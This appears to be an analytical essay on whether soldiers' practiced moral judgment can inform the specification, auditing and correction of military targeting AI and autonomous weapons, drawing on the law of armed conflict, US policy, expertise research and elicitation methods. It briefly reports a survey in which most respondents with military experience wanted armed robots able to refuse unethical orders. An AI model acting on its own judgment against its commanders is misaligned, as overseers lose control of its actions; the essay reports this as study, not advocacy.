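# Soldiers' Moral Judgment as the Source of Machine Ethics in War

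## The claim and the background it needs

Armies are giving software more of the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets. The software must stay within moral and legal limits, which it gets from a *specification*. A specification is whatever determines how the machine should behave, such as written rules, numerical thresholds, training examples and test standards. The people who produce specifications draw partly on the experience of soldiers who have had to make decisions about lethal force. *Practiced moral judgment* is the ability, gained by making such decisions and learning from the results, to judge rightly about using force.

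Suppose a patrol has shot an enemy fighter, who now lies thirty yards away, still moving, with one arm under his body. The law of armed conflict protects wounded combatants only if they have stopped fighting, and many fight on. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) give the test as whether a reasonable fighter, in these circumstances, would take this person to be refraining from hostile acts. That rule does not settle what the man is doing with his hidden arm, and Sari and Evans add that the International Committee of the Red Cross acknowledges that it can be extremely hard to tell in the middle of combat whether someone has stopped fighting.

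An experienced commander adds a sense of what to look at. A hand that goes to the thigh and stays there is probably pressing on a wound, but one that keeps moving toward a pouch may be reaching for a weapon. She may know that fighters in this valley have pulled grenades on medics, or that they never have. She knows the nineteen-year-old beside her is frightened and will read any twitch as a threat. She sees that the patrol has cover, so it can shout and wait ten seconds. Little of this would fit in a rule, and some of it would be wrong in the next valley. She also makes a value judgment about how much risk her soldiers should take for the sake of a man who was shooting at them a minute ago.

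In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from close combat in Afghanistan that soldiers infer intent from context and social cues in a way software cannot. For example, a child crouched by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. But experience doesn't make soldiers' judgment reliable, and the essay begins with a mistake Ramos made. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains, Ramos gave permission to fire because radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all agreed on the target. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still opposes letting a machine make the decision.

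### Five premises

The claim to be tested is that automating such decisions erodes the knowledge people need to keep the machines within acceptable limits. The argument for it has five premises.

1. **Specifications draw on practiced judgment.** Whoever writes the rules, sets the thresholds or labels the training images relies on what soldiers learned by deciding. This is false if lawyers and engineers can get nearly everything they need from treaties, test ranges and sensor data.
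2. **Practice forms that judgment and maintains it.** Perhaps it doesn't. Good judgment might come mainly from upbringing, schooling or temperament, and combat might teach bad lessons as readily as good ones.
3. **Automation removes the practice.** Machines might instead take over only decisions that taught nobody much, such as shooting down incoming rockets, while people go on making the hard ones.
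4. **Those who specify, audit and correct machines then lose what they need.** An army could escape this by finding the judgment elsewhere, for instance among veterans or allies, or because its specialists never depended on field experience in the first place.
5. **Stored specifications cannot make up the loss.** If a good enough record of past judgments keeps working after the people who could have produced it are gone, the loss may be sad without being dangerous.

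Each premise can fail separately, and the failures have different consequences. Someone who thinks stored specifications are good enough can accept every other premise and still see no reason to worry. Someone who thinks combat mostly teaches bad lessons might even welcome automation. Evidence for one premise also often doesn't support another. For example, a study showing that operators lose a skill would leave open whether anyone who audits machines ever used that skill. The philosopher Shannon Vallor gives the most developed argument for the middle premises in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), which holds that moral skill takes repeated practice and that automation can take the practice away.

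The claim is awkward to test because part of it can't be checked until a new generation of officers takes over. The officers who help write the first specifications learned their trade before the machines arrived. If those early systems behave well, that is some evidence that soldiers' judgment can go into a specification, but very little evidence about what happens when later officers have to revise one.

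The spread of automation is easy to show. Sari and Evans cite estimates that put world spending on military AI at about $4.6 billion in 2022 and above $10 billion in 2025. They also report that the Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform, let US forces significantly raise the volume and tempo of their operations in Iran. The Pentagon is now building a separate command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo dated November 30, 2026, and reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability and gives the project until December 4 to direct the services on career fields for robotics. The memo covers unmanned systems, though, and a remote pilot may still make every decision for a drone, so more robots do not necessarily mean fewer human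 judgments.

### What the law leaves open

A weapon's specification has to cover at least four kinds of limit. Three are duties under the law of armed conflict, and a force's own commanders set the fourth.

*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A truck taking shells to an artillery battery is a military objective, but the same model of truck taking flour to a village is not. Sari and Evans use a similar case to distinguish factual determinations from legal ones. Software makes a factual determination when it labels an object as a certain class of vehicle, and a legal one when it marks that vehicle as a lawful target. People who delegate either task must still obey the law, so they need some way of knowing that the machine's answers are acceptable. An engineer can measure the accuracy of the labels by counting vehicles, but measuring the accuracy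 of the legal determinations requires someone who can judge whether each vehicle was a lawful target.

*Proportionality* forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. A sniper on the roof of an apartment block is a lawful target, but a bomb that would bring the block down on thirty residents is very hard to justify. The military advantage would be greater if the roof held the headquarters directing an offensive, but there is no agreed number of civilian deaths that a given advantage justifies. Proportionality also depends on what the commander could expect beforehand. A reckless strike may happen to kill nobody, and a careful one may kill a family no one could have known was there, so casualty figures alone are not enough to label past strikes as right or wrong for a machine to learn from.

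*Precautions in attack* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a weapon and a time that reduce the harm, and giving warning. The duty to warn shows how much the wording leaves to the judgment of the person applying it. An attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. As Sari and Evans point out, the rule does not define which effects trigger the duty, what makes a warning effective, or which circumstances excuse an attacker from giving one. Telephoning residents an hour ahead makes sense when the target is a weapons store, but much less sense when it is a rocket crew that could drive away in that time.

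*Rules of engagement* are orders about when, where and how a force may use violence. They are often stricter than the law, and commanders change them from mission to mission. If a platoon takes fire from a farmhouse, the law might permit an air strike on it. But that month's rules might forbid bombing any dwelling unless the platoon cannot withdraw, because headquarters wants to keep the district's support. If last month's rules allowed the strike, a machine still using them would be wrong even though the law had not changed. Rules of engagement look like the easiest of the four to program, and parts of them are, since a no-strike boundary is only a line on a map, but it is harder to program a machine to judge whether the platoon really cannot withdraw.

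According to Sari and Evans, states deliberately drafted these rules in general terms because war is confused and changeable, and a rule with fixed benchmarks would fit too few situations. This leaves the rules' meaning uncertain, and some of the resulting disagreements among states and commentators are old, deep and unresolved. The vagueness supports the claim's first premise, because whoever turns an open rule into machine behavior has to decide what the rule leaves unsettled, and the "reasonable fighter" test suggests relying on people who have fought. But it also creates a problem for the claim, because experience does not give a commander's answer to a disputed question legal authority, and another commander with the same years in the field may answer differently.

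### Weapons and software that recommends

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a drone that searches an area and dives on any tank it recognizes. A *decision-support system* proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. A program that gives a targeting officer a list of forty buildings in order of priority is decision support, even if the officer quickly approves all forty.

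The difference matters to the third premise because the two technologies remove practice in different ways. With an autonomous weapon, a commander makes an earlier, more general decision to release the weapon in a given area for a given time, and nobody decides whether to strike a particular tank. With decision support, someone does decide about each building, at least on paper. How much judgment that person exercises depends on how much time they have, what the screen shows and whether they can realistically disagree.

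The line is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that people often confuse the categories, and that some weapons able to run autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy keeps a person in the sequence. Changing the policy would reclassify these weapons without changing their hardware. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, would redraw the boundary and treat the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This proposal has some merit, because the moral judgment lies in choosing the target and the munition only carries out that choice. Keeping two terms is still useful here because it draws attention to whether a person made the decision.

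### Specifying, auditing and correcting

Both kinds of system need human judgment at three points, and the tasks differ enough that an army could keep human judgment at one point and lose it at another.

*Specifying* means deciding in advance what the machine should do. For the wounded fighter, someone must decide which movements count as hostile, how long the machine should wait, and when it should stop and refer the case to a person. This is difficult because the situations that matter most may be ones nobody anticipated.

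*Auditing* means examining what the machine does, in tests or in service, and judging whether it is acceptable. Checking that the output matches the specification takes no moral judgment, but the auditor needs it to recognize output that matches the specification and is still wrong. Legal review of a new weapon is a form of auditing. Opaque software makes auditing harder because, as Sari and Evans note, an operator who cannot tell what factors a system used cannot be sure that its conclusion about someone's status is lawful.

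*Correcting* begins after something has gone wrong. If a machine fires on a man who was reaching for a bandage, an investigator has to work out whether the sensors misread the hand, whether the rule was bad, or whether the decision was defensible despite its terrible outcome. Those findings lead to different repairs, and treating a defensible decision as an error can make the next version worse. Correction is probably the first task to suffer when experience goes out of date. A retired officer can help write a specification from memory, but the failures that need correcting tend to come from enemies and places the officer never saw.

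### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it on January 25, 2023, and was still in force in June 2026. On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. In July, Tan described the update as still pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so the 2023 version may no longer be current.

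Under that wording, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive explains what level is appropriate or who decides. Read strictly, the sentence also requires only that the weapon's design leave room for judgment, which cannot ensure that the people using it have any judgment to exercise. The same passage provides for training, but only on the system in question.

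The sentence also doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The 2023 text is looser than a department statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, which says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop." Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar group of three must approve them again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous ones and operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided those systems target objects and not people. The defensive systems operate in conditions similar to the uncluttered settings, such as open ocean and high altitude, where Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work.

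The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which on its face leaves out much decision-support software, and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not bind the CIA. In a letter to the defense secretary a week after the presidential memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked about safeguards for both weapons and AI-generated targeting recommendations, and worried that a hurried revision could curtail commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The memorandum gives some ground for this worry. It stresses rapid adoption, the chain of command, and reliable, controllable systems, but the phrase "human judgment" does not appear in its public text. A classified annex was to follow.

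The 2023 directive also shows where soldiers' judgment would have to enter the official process. First, the under secretary for research and engineering and the chief digital and AI officer must turn the department's ethical principles for AI into "concrete, testable requirements." One of those principles is that personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care. Testing officials then evaluate weapons under realistic conditions, the general counsel coordinates the weapons' legal review, and the services must monitor for changes in a system or its surroundings that call for new tests.

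## What experienced soldiers know, and how reliable their judgment is

An official who must turn "appropriate levels of judgment" into testable requirements needs to know what good judgment about the use of force is and whether experienced soldiers have it. Psychologists can answer part of this. Since the 1980s they have studied how experts decide under pressure, but mostly to learn whether the decisions worked, not whether they were morally right.

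### How experts decide under pressure

In 1986 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues published a study of how fire commanders make good decisions when they have no time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, which was enough, although the researchers had expected them to weigh one against another. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes the resulting explanation, the *recognition-primed decision* model. A commander notices cues, such as signs that a house may collapse, that fit a pattern in memory built up over a decade or more of real and imagined fires. The pattern brings a plausible option to mind, and the commander imagines carrying it out. If it works, the commander acts on it. If it has a flaw, the commander modifies it, and turns to the next most plausible option only if the flaw is hard to fix. Researchers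 have since found the same process in other fields, including military command and control.

Much of what the commander uses is *tacit knowledge*, which people can act on but cannot fully put into words. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not describe how.

Suppose a squad leader enters a market street at ten in the morning and finds the shutters down and the street empty. She has seen this before, and it usually meant that the residents were expecting an ambush. Her first idea is to get everyone behind the wall on the left and put machine-gun fire into the upper windows opposite. Then she imagines the rounds going through the mud brick, and remembers that families in this town wait out trouble in their back rooms. She decides to move everyone behind the wall but hold fire unless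 someone shoots.

The empty street is both a tactical and a moral cue. It makes an attack more likely, and it also means that the people who have vanished are probably indoors nearby. A person's posture can be both kinds of cue too. Someone crouching with both hands over his head is probably frightened, while someone watching the patrol from behind a doorframe might be frightened or might be counting rifles. The mental test gives the squad leader a chance to notice who else the plan would hurt, but the model doesn't guarantee that she will. A leader who has learned to picture only her own casualties will run the same test and find the machine-gun plan satisfactory. The model explains how experts quickly find an option that works, but what counts as working depends on what the expert cares about.

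Even Heller (2023), a leading critic of appeals to human judgment, grants in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that people read some of these cues better than machines. In a case taken from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother yells at her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller accepts that if the guns look real and she shouts nothing as clear as "toy," a human soldier would understand her fear better than a machine and would be more likely to recognize that the children are playing. Heller then makes the boys fifteen and the soldier a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and recently saw a close friend die, which makes a serious mistake very likely. The argument is persuasive about the recruit, but how far it applies to a veteran depends on what soldiers learn from years of combat.

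### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Klein studied experts whose intuitions go right. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. Both hold that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them, including good feedback. Burning buildings and sick infants offer such cues, but long-range political forecasting does not, and the experienced forecasters in one large study did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A later handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treats it as settled that expertise in decision making exists, but only under conditions that researchers can specify.

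In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. The physician didn't wash their hands between patients, so the checks gave the patients typhoid and the hunches came true.

Close combat partly meets the first condition. Preparing an ambush leaves traces, so an infantry leader who has patrolled the same district for eight months has had something to learn from. But unlike a fire, the enemy also learns, and will stop leaving a particular trace once patrols react to it.

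The bigger problem is that soldiers get better feedback on some mistakes than on others. A soldier who wrongly holds fire may find out within seconds. If he wrongly shoots a man who was reaching for a phone, the patrol may move on, the report may list the man as a fighter, and the unit may never learn otherwise. Errors of restraint are therefore much easier to learn from than errors of violence, so soldiers learn to shoot sooner. Their predictions could even cause the outcomes that seem to confirm them. For example, a unit that expects a village to be hostile might search it so roughly that it becomes hostile.

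Soldiers who strike from a distance learn even less. Heller points out that bombardiers and artillery crews never see the people they kill. A drone operator sees the target, but the picture lacks many of the behavioral cues needed to read someone's intentions. After ten years of accurate fire missions, an artillery officer may have excellent judgment about where shells land but almost none about who was in the houses they hit, unless someone checked and reported back. The claim's first premise, that specifications draw on practiced judgment, therefore needs a narrower reading. Practiced moral judgment depends on how often a person has made moral decisions and then learned the results, which years of service measure poorly.

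Skill of this kind is also uneven across tasks. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm in the professions. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard accounting data and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of occupations that found expertise among test pilots and photo interpreters, and poor performance among intelligence analysts and court judges. Targeting involves work like that of all four. The same officer could plausibly be very good at telling a mortar tube from a drainpipe and no better than a beginner at estimating how many people sleep in an apartment block.

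Experts also cannot tell by introspection which of their intuitions to trust. People's confidence depends heavily on how consistent the evidence is, so weak but consistent evidence can make them certain of something false. Ramos's mistake in the Khowst mountains, where three sources agreed on the wrong location, looks like an example.

Heller adds experiments on how quick judgments go wrong. In one, military cadets saw a photograph of a face, then glimpsed a man holding a gun or a common object such as a drill, and had to decide at once whether to shoot. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In another, operators of the Patriot air defense system judged whether aircraft were friendly, and made more errors when the misleading information came early in the track. In a third, students holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other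 people's hands than students holding a ball were.

These results are weaker evidence against veterans' judgment, since cadets and students have little combat experience, and Kahneman and Klein think such errors arise where people lack a skilled response. That explanation fits the Patriot operators less well, because they were doing a version of their own job. Heller also describes a bias that experience can cause. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, so a soldier who has survived an ambush by a man with a rifle under his robes will tend to overestimate the danger from the next man in robes.

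### Experiments on proportionality

Feedback can improve only part of an officer's judgment about proportionality. If a commander expects an attack to kill five civilians, an investigator can later find out how many died, and the commander can use the result to make better estimates. But whether five deaths would be excessive is a judgment about value, which no investigator can settle by finding out what happened.

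De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested how reliably people judge how much collateral harm to civilians is legitimate. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialize in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Each read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about the harm that would be legitimate in them. The study examined whether the experts' answers converged, whether answers changed with the factors that ought to matter, and whether biases affected them.

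Unlike the laypeople, the academics and officers responded well to the relevant factors and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on answers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. The degree of agreement also differed a good deal between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers.

People can understand a principle equally well and still disagree this much. In an invented example, one officer would accept four civilian deaths to kill a company commander and twelve to kill a brigade commander, while another would accept twenty and sixty. Both think the brigade commander is worth three times as much as the company commander, but the second officer permits five times as many deaths. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, who co-wrote the study, calls the missing quantity a coefficient, the number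 by which to multiply military value to get the permitted civilian deaths. The researchers had hoped that experts would help them find it.

So a designer could learn from officers which factors a machine should consider and in which direction each should shift the decision, but not where to set the threshold. The average of the officers' answers would depend on the share of Americans in the sample, and there is no reason to think the average officer is right. Whoever has the authority to set policy should choose the threshold, with officers as advisers.

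A written scenario leaves out most of what a targeting staff would know, and officers who share a headquarters, a mission and rules of engagement may well agree more closely than the participants in the experiment did. But the participants were not in combat, so fear and exhaustion cannot explain their disagreement.

Other studies suggest some sources of the disagreement. For a doctoral dissertation, Roblyer (2009) ran two experiments with military officers and defense civilians. Participants supported an attack more when the target was more valuable and when they expected fewer civilian deaths, which is consistent with the law. In some cases their decisions also depended on whether they were winning or losing the conflict. This may be justified, since a losing side may have more to gain from destroying a given target. But Roblyer had predicted the effect from prospect theory, according to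 which people's willingness to take risks changes when they face losses. A change in risk tolerance is a poor reason to accept more civilian deaths.

Politics may also affect these judgments. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) reports experiments on the largest number of civilian deaths people would accept. Individual moral values were the strongest and most consistent influence on the answers, and left and right still differed in a study conducted during the outbreak of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023. If officers resemble these participants, part of their disagreement is unrelated to how much combat they have seen, and more experience would not remove it.

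*In Bello Proportionality*, by three of the 2020 study's researchers, argues that disagreement this wide casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person acting. Amichai Cohen, a lawyer at the Israel Democracy Institute, would emphasize procedure, including what a force does before it decides to attack and how it investigates afterwards. Procedure is easier to build into a machine or a test, because an auditor can check whether a step took place, but it still doesn't give the machine a number for acceptable civilian harm.

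### Arkin's case against soldiers as a model

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin raises a more basic objection, that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in the horror of battle, even with training. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. Designers can also build it without anger, fear or "scenario fulfillment," the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into the story they already expect. Arkin says this tendency probably contributed to the USS Vincennes disaster of 1988, when the American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner. The disaster also prompted the US Navy to fund research on decisions under stress, which helped to establish Klein's field.

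Arkin's main evidence about recent soldiers is a survey from the war in Iraq. Working for the Army surgeon general, the Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between late August and early October 2006. The survey was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*.

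| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needless damage to private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

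Across both services, 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or by damaging property unnecessarily.

According to HuffPost, officials said they had sampled the units with the most exposure to combat, so the figures are a poor guide to American troops in general but a fairly good one to the soldiers whose experience this inquiry is about. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official who said that troops with such thoughts had not acted on them, and who credited leadership and training. This is hard to reconcile with the 10% who reported mistreating people or property, though it may be true of torture.

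In the survey, combat experience, and especially the loss of a team member, was associated with more ethical violations. This bears directly on the second premise, that practice forms and maintains good judgment. The survey does not establish that combat caused the violations, since troops in the worst districts also had more opportunities to commit them. Still, the soldiers with the most practice were not the best behaved, and anyone who thinks practice teaches moral judgment has to explain why. Most likely, combat teaches soldiers to recognize danger, while grief and anger weaken their concern for civilians.

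Heller bases a newer and broader version of Arkin's argument on the psychology of bias, and expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law better than people do. Schwarz and Renic (2025) criticized Heller's argument in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, and Heller (2025) answered them in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

### Considered judgment, and whose

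*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) takes the limits in its design from the laws of war and rules of engagement, and nobody proposes a machine that copies the average conduct of tired and angry infantrymen. Defenders of soldiers' judgment can reply that they mean what the best practitioners would say on reflection. A veteran who helps to write a rule about wounded fighters has slept, has no one to avenge, and can spend a week on a decision that once took two seconds. Most of the failings in Arkin's list concern how people act in battle, and people can fall short of a standard that they know well. Heller even supplies a premise for the reply by insisting that autonomous weapons do not decide anything, because they carry out targeting rules that people chose. If so, it matters a great deal how good those people's judgment is.

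A study that Kahneman and Klein describe gives the reply some support. In it, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and a researcher built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied each clinician's policy without the day-to-day inconsistency. A machine might similarly apply a good officer's policy more consistently than the officer does. But the researcher could check the diagnoses against independent ones, and there is no such check for a judgment that harm was excessive.

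The reply also depends on finding the best practitioners. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually rely on colleagues' opinions, which Kahneman and Klein accept only if the colleagues agree and there is evidence that their agreement reflects real success. Firefighters can say that a fire would not have spread so far if a certain captain had been there. Soldiers may say something similar about an officer who wins firefights and brings everyone home, but that is a different achievement from good moral judgment. An officer who called off a strike because the courtyard looked wrong may have saved a family and have no evidence of it. In units like those in the 2006 survey, where many would not commit to reporting a comrade who killed an innocent person, the officer with the best moral judgment could even be less popular because of it.

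Formal selection may not be better. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as certain. A more promising method would be to look for officers whose estimates of civilian harm proved accurate when checked afterwards. This would identify officers who foresee harm well, but it would not settle how much harm they should accept.

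### The reasonable military commander

The law of armed conflict also uses practitioners' judgment as a standard. Lawyers commonly judge proportionality by asking what a *reasonable military commander* would have concluded in the attacker's position with the information available at the time. An attacking commander's belief that the harm was acceptable must be one that a competent commander could reasonably hold, not just a sincere one.

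In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal applied this standard to the weighing of military advantage against civilian harm. It conceded that commanders with different doctrines, combat experience and national histories would not always agree in close cases. De Wijze and colleagues later found much the same by experiment. In 2018, lawyers were still discussing what the standard entails, and Henderson took up the question after a panel at an Israeli military conference.

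George Lucas, a philosopher of military ethics whom Heller quotes, complains that the law "offloads" the troubling questions onto practitioners and then holds them responsible for the answers. This is at least workable for people, because a court can listen to a commander's reasons and condemn only decisions that no reasonable commander would have made. Several different decisions can therefore be lawful. But a machine that must decide for itself whether to attack needs one answer in advance. If its designer asks reasonable commanders, they will give several answers, and the designer will have to choose among them.

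## Drawing out judgment through interviews, surveys and test scenarios

Before a designer can choose among commanders' answers, someone has to find out what those answers are and what led to them. This is the purpose of *elicitation*, which means drawing out an expert's knowledge in a form that other people or machines can use. Simply asking experts to explain their decisions yields little. An officer who held fire because something "didn't look right" may have perceived something real, but that description is too vague for an engineer to use. Interviews about past decisions can recover some of the cues behind such a judgment, while test scenarios are better at showing how a person weighs one good against another. The best-developed examples come from firefighters and medics, so it matters how far these methods apply to decisions to kill.

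### An interview about one decision

*Cognitive task analysis* is the study of what people notice, know and decide while they work. One of its main tools is the *critical decision method*, in which an interviewer takes an expert back over one real incident several times, asking different questions each time. Klein and colleagues developed the method by interviewing fire commanders. By the time Klein and MacGregor (1988) described it for the US Army in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, researchers had also used it with paramedics and tank platoon leaders.

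The incident should be unusual, fairly recent, and one that someone with less experience might have handled badly. Interviewers learn little from routine cases because any trained person can manage them. Choosing an incident is harder for the use of force than it was for fires, because a decision not to shoot may go unrecorded. An interviewer who picked incidents from a unit's records would therefore collect mostly shootings. It would be better to ask soldiers about a time when they could have fired and didn't.

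In an invented interview, a sergeant remembers a night on a ridge above a road where a bomb had killed two people the week before. The interviewer lets him tell the story without interrupting, which gives an overview and puts him at ease. The story takes half a minute. The gunner saw two men digging near the road at two in the morning, the sergeant told him to hold fire, and the men turned out to be farmers.

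Next they build a timeline and draw a map. At 1:52 the gunner reports two warm shapes, and at 1:55 the sergeant takes over the sight. He decides to hold at 1:56. A third man brings a lamp at 2:01, and at 2:10 water starts running down a ditch. The sergeant had first said that the lamp showed the men were farmers, but the timeline shows that he decided five minutes before he saw it. On the map he puts the men on the far side of the ditch, well away from the culvert where the last bomb had been, which he also hadn't mentioned.

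The interviewer then goes back to 1:56 and asks about the decision. Klein and MacGregor's questions cover the cues the expert used, the goals at that moment, similar past incidents, missing information, and the other options, including those a less experienced person might have chosen. The sergeant now says the hole was long and shallow, and both men had their backs to the road. In his experience, when two men plant a bomb, one keeps watch. He had also seen farmers clear ditches at night in another village, where families took turns with the water. He thinks a new lieutenant would have seen men digging in the dark beside that road, which was what the briefing had warned about.

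Finally, the interviewer changes the facts and asks "what if." Klein and MacGregor treated these hypotheticals as one of several kinds of probe, and found it especially useful to ask what might have happened without a particular action. The sergeant says he would have sent up a flare if one of the men had been watching the road. If a convoy had been due in ten minutes, he would have radioed it to stop. Asked what he would have done if the radio had been dead, he thinks for a while and says he would probably have fired near the men, but he isn't sure that would have been right.

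A designer could test some of these answers, for example by showing other experienced sergeants footage of people digging to see whether they rely on the same cues. The answer about the convoy contains a value judgment, because the sergeant would accept a delay to avoid killing two men who might be farmers. The last answer goes beyond his experience, so writing it down as a rule would give a guess the same standing as his other answers.

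These interviews can produce useful material. In the paramedic study, researchers listed the cues paramedics used to recognize heart attack victims, sometimes before the standard symptoms appeared, and the list became the basis for a training video. Elicitation can also lead people to decide against automation. Klein and MacGregor once gave a sponsor short case studies of how expert data analysts worked, to help it decide whether to build a computer system with the same expertise. Once the sponsor understood the work better, it abandoned the project.

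### What experts leave out

Even a good interview doesn't capture everything behind a decision. Klein and MacGregor had particular trouble obtaining the cues behind decisions that experts made by recognition, and more success when the experts had had time to deliberate. This is a problem for anyone specifying a weapon, because soldiers are least able to explain the split-second decisions that a machine might take over.

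Written procedures leave out some of what practitioners know. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting the visible floors of buildings downtown. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. The trick worked, but no one would put it in an official procedure. Hoffman believes that all practitioners in complex jobs have knowledge of this kind, and that much of it departs from what they are supposed to do. A forecaster risks little by admitting this, but a soldier who explains how his platoon really applied the rules of engagement may be confessing to an offense, so he has good reason to describe the official procedure instead.

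Researchers can't easily measure how much an expert's account leaves out, because they would need a complete account to compare it with. They can count what their questions added to the expert's first account. The sergeant first gave one reason, which was wrong, and questioning brought out at least four cues. But this count is only a minimum, since it excludes anything the questions did not bring out.

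The sample of experts is also uneven. Klein and MacGregor warn that senior people may be too busy for long interviews, and that the best qualified may dislike talking about their work. Memory also distorts their accounts. Klein and MacGregor found that people remembered critical incidents well even after a year, partly because they had thought about and discussed them since. But a story that a platoon has retold for a year has probably also become tidier. The sergeant now knows that the men were farmers. If the men had been planting a bomb, he might remember the same shallow hole as the clue he missed.

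### A survey about armed robots

A cheaper approach is to survey many people about what they want from a machine. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, by Moshkina and Arkin, reports an early online survey that closed in October 2007 with 430 usable responses, 127 of them from people with military experience. The participants were self-selected, so the results don't represent soldiers in general.

Among those with military experience, 58% wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 39% wanted the same standards. Sixty percent agreed that a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order, while 27% disagreed. Eighty-five percent accepted an autonomous robot for reconnaissance, but only 32% accepted one for crowd control, where it would deal with civilians.

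These answers are too general to guide a design. A designer who learns that a robot may refuse unethical orders still has to find out which orders are unethical. But the preference for higher standards is a problem for any plan to copy soldiers, because a machine that matched them would fall short of what most of these respondents want. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) makes a related point about AI generally, that much research takes what a human would do as the benchmark, although studies show that people don't always judge humans and AI systems in the same way.

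### Building a profile of a decision-maker

The most systematic attempt to measure how military experts make hard choices is In the Moment, a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In announcing it, DARPA (2022) mentioned combat as well as medical triage and disaster relief, and noted that two seasoned leaders might make different tactical decisions in the same situation. The program aims to measure this disagreement and then reproduce it. Its hypothesis, according to DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, is that people will be more willing to hand difficult decisions to an algorithm if it is aligned with them personally. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as willingness to delegate, and contrasts the program's focus on human characteristics with the usual focus on error rates.

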